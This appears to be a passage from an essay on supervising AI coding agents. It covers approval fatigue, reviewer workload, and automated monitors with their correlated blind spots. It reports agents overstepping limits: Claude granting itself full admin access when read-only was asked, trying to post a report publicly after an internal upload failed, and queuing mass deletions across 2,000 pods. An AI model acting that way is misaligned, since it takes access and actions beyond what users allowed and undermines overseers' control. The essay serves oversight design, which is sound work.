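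A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a faster procedure. Monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert has the highest priority, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September job ran much longer than that, though it is unclear whether its alert had the highest priority.

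Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how quickly the agent can do harm. It is plenty for an agent that spends an afternoon rewriting the wrong part of a program. But over a 100 Mbps connection, an agent could send out a stolen password in a fraction of a second and about 440 megabytes of data in 35 seconds. Protection against such actions has to be in place before they start, as with a robot's force limits. Microsoft took this approach with its Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) explains that human review made the agent safer but limited its autonomy, so the company moved control into the software around the model.

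### When the agent doesn't ask

AI Agent Economy's blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that, in a February 2026 study by Anthropic, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Stopping to ask helps when the agent detects that an instruction is unclear, but not when it is confidently wrong, like a robot that neatly puts away the wrong mug.

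Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a case inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check detected the mismatch. A supervisor who only answered the agent's questions might never have learned of the mismatch.

When an agent does ask, the reviewer often doesn't know what it has been doing. Suppose the agent has worked for an hour and now asks to delete everything in a folder whose name it has stored in a variable. The command looks routine, but if the variable is empty, it may delete far more than that folder's contents. The reviewer can't tell from the command alone whether the variable is empty.

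A reviewer who checks one action at a time also can't tell where hours or days of work are heading, as OpenAI points out in its work on long-running models. An approval request should therefore include the original instruction, a summary of what the agent has changed so far, and the effect of the next command, such as "deletes 4,312 files, 12 of them edited today".

### Approving by habit

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported an approval rate of roughly 93 per cent in May and 97 per cent in August.

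Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge than commands and come up less often. Users must have rejected some plans over taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that they were reading the plans.

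Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The company was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, the result is so poor that most users seem unlikely to review carefully, and the decline fits what happens to people who screen for rare targets.

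Many users turn off permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. Anthropic's February study, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, tracked this shift as people gained experience. According to Blockchain News, new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this share passed 40 per cent by the time they had used the agent 750 times. Over the same range of experience, users went from interrupting about 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a person's messages) to about 9 per cent.

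Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention than approving every step, but the interruption figure doesn't measure how many problems they miss. People who approve each action have less need to interrupt, and users probably interrupt sometimes because they have changed their minds. They may also interrupt only after a harmful command has run.

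### One reviewer for 200 agents

Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents, each of which asks for approval every five minutes, and one person reviews all the requests. (The numbers are invented, apart from the approval rate.) That person has

$$\frac{3{,}600\text{ seconds}}{200\times12\text{ requests}}=1.5\text{ seconds per decision}$$

At Anthropic's approval rate of 97 per cent, the reviewer would have to pick out 72 requests to reject from the 2,400 that arrive each hour. They would have seen 50 requests after 75 seconds. Beyond that number, Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands.

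If each request needs 30 seconds of review, the work takes 20 reviewers, or 29 to keep them busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. By the fan-out formula, one person could manage only if each agent worked alone for about 100 minutes between reviews. Agents very rarely worked alone that long in everyday use at the start of 2026. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the February study, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, and only 1 in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

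Agents can now work alone for much longer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999, and no researcher steered them. If a person had spent one minute reviewing each hour of each agent's work, the review would have taken about 478 hours. Anthropic instead gave each agent an isolated environment with no internet access. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all the actions afterwards.

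Requests from 200 agents may also arrive together. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of experiments by Anthropic, reports that agents built on the same model vary little and tend to make the same key decisions. If all 200 stop over one confusing instruction, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes. As in the enlarged robot fleet, better agents would make fewer ordinary requests, but this surge might not shrink.

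Unlike robotaxis stopped at a dark junction, the waiting agents don't block an ambulance. They are more dangerous if they all misread the instruction and carry on. A reviewer who accepts the first agent's interpretation will probably accept the other 199, because their agreement looks like confirmation even though it is the same interpretation repeated 200 times.

Agents can share equipment as well as a model. Martin reports that when 100 agents ran on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved that problem, but the agents still used the same model.

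### Where software is easier to supervise, and where it is harder

A paused AI agent doesn't fall over, as a robot might, and it can usually wait all night for an answer. It can also prepare its work in a private copy of the code, so that nothing takes effect until someone accepts the result. If the change is wrong, the company can often restore the previous version, whereas a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage.

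Software can also record every command, file change and message, whereas a robot's cameras may miss a hand behind a cupboard door. But pausing an agent can cause problems. An agent that stops partway through moving customer records may leave them split between the old database and the new one, so it needs a safe stopping point.

| Agent's action | Typical time to harm | Can someone undo it? | Main protection |
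|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a private copy of the code | Hours or days, until someone accepts the change | Yes | Review of the finished change |
| Starts expensive computing jobs | Minutes to hours | The money is gone | Spending limit, then a remote stop |
| Deletes live customer records | Under a second | Only from a backup | Automatic block, then careful approval |
| Sends confidential data outside the company | Under a second | No | No route out without approval |

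The last two rows resemble a robot's fast failures. In another case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked it. If the report had gone out, the company could have deleted the page but not the copies other people had already made.

Speed also makes mistakes larger. Claude once tried to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a cloud system runs its software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A robot would need a long time to repeat an action 2,000 times, and somebody would probably notice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

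An AI agent's work is also harder to take in at a glance than a robot's. An operator can often spot a pan near a child in a second, but there is no equivalent picture for code. Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, ran to 13 million lines. The later proof was a seventh as long, and reading it at one line per second would still take three weeks without sleep.

The proof-checking language Lean verifies every step of the agents' proof, so a person only has to confirm that the agents proved the right statement. Most work has no such checker. A program can pass all its tests and still charge customers twice in a situation the tests don't cover, so Martin's result is weak evidence that 1,000 agents could safely run a company's billing system.

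### Putting an automated monitor first

An automated monitor can check every action without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent) and did equally well late in a session. In ordinary use, Claude usually responds to a block by looking for a safer route or asking the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

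Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the sessions with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used each for different kinds of work.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 200 agents' actions is dangerous, and the monitor catches 89 per cent of those, with false alarms on 2 per cent of the safe ones. The reviewer then sees about 50 requests an hour instead of 2,400, which leaves 72 seconds for each. About one dangerous action gets past the monitor every four hours. A reviewer who saw all 2,400 requests and performed like Anthropic's testers would let through about two dangerous actions an hour.

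OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it monitors. At that rate, monitoring 200 agents would cost about as much as running 40 more, which is still far less than paying 29 reviewers.

The main objection is that the monitor may share the agents' blind spots, especially if both use the same model. An agent that thinks a customer list is harmless test data may send it out, and a monitor with the same misconception will let it. Anthropic's experiment doesn't answer this objection, because it tested how well the check catches dangerous commands that the researchers planted, not mistakes that Claude makes sincerely.

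In the experiment, testers were less likely to catch a command if the monitor had also missed it. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the monitor blocked (137 of 937), but only 5 per cent of those it let through (6 of 116). Having a tired person approve whatever the monitor passes would therefore add very little.

A second monitor helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also misses 11 per cent of dangerous actions, but independently of the first, a dangerous action by one of the 200 agents gets past both monitors about every 34 hours. If it misses half of what the first one missed, that happens about every eight hours. A company can make the monitors' errors less alike by building the second on another developer's model or giving it different evidence. For example, OpenAI's system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, then passes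 suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators that examine the model's actions and reasoning.

Fixed limits don't depend on any model's judgement. An agent with no internet connection can't send out the customer list, even if it mistakes the list for something else. Where an agent does need to send data or delete live records, a simple rule should send the request to a person even if every monitor approves it. Anthropic itself still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If the 200 agents make eight such requests an hour, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each request and 30 seconds on each of the 50 flagged actions. That would keep the reviewer busy only 68 per cent of the time.
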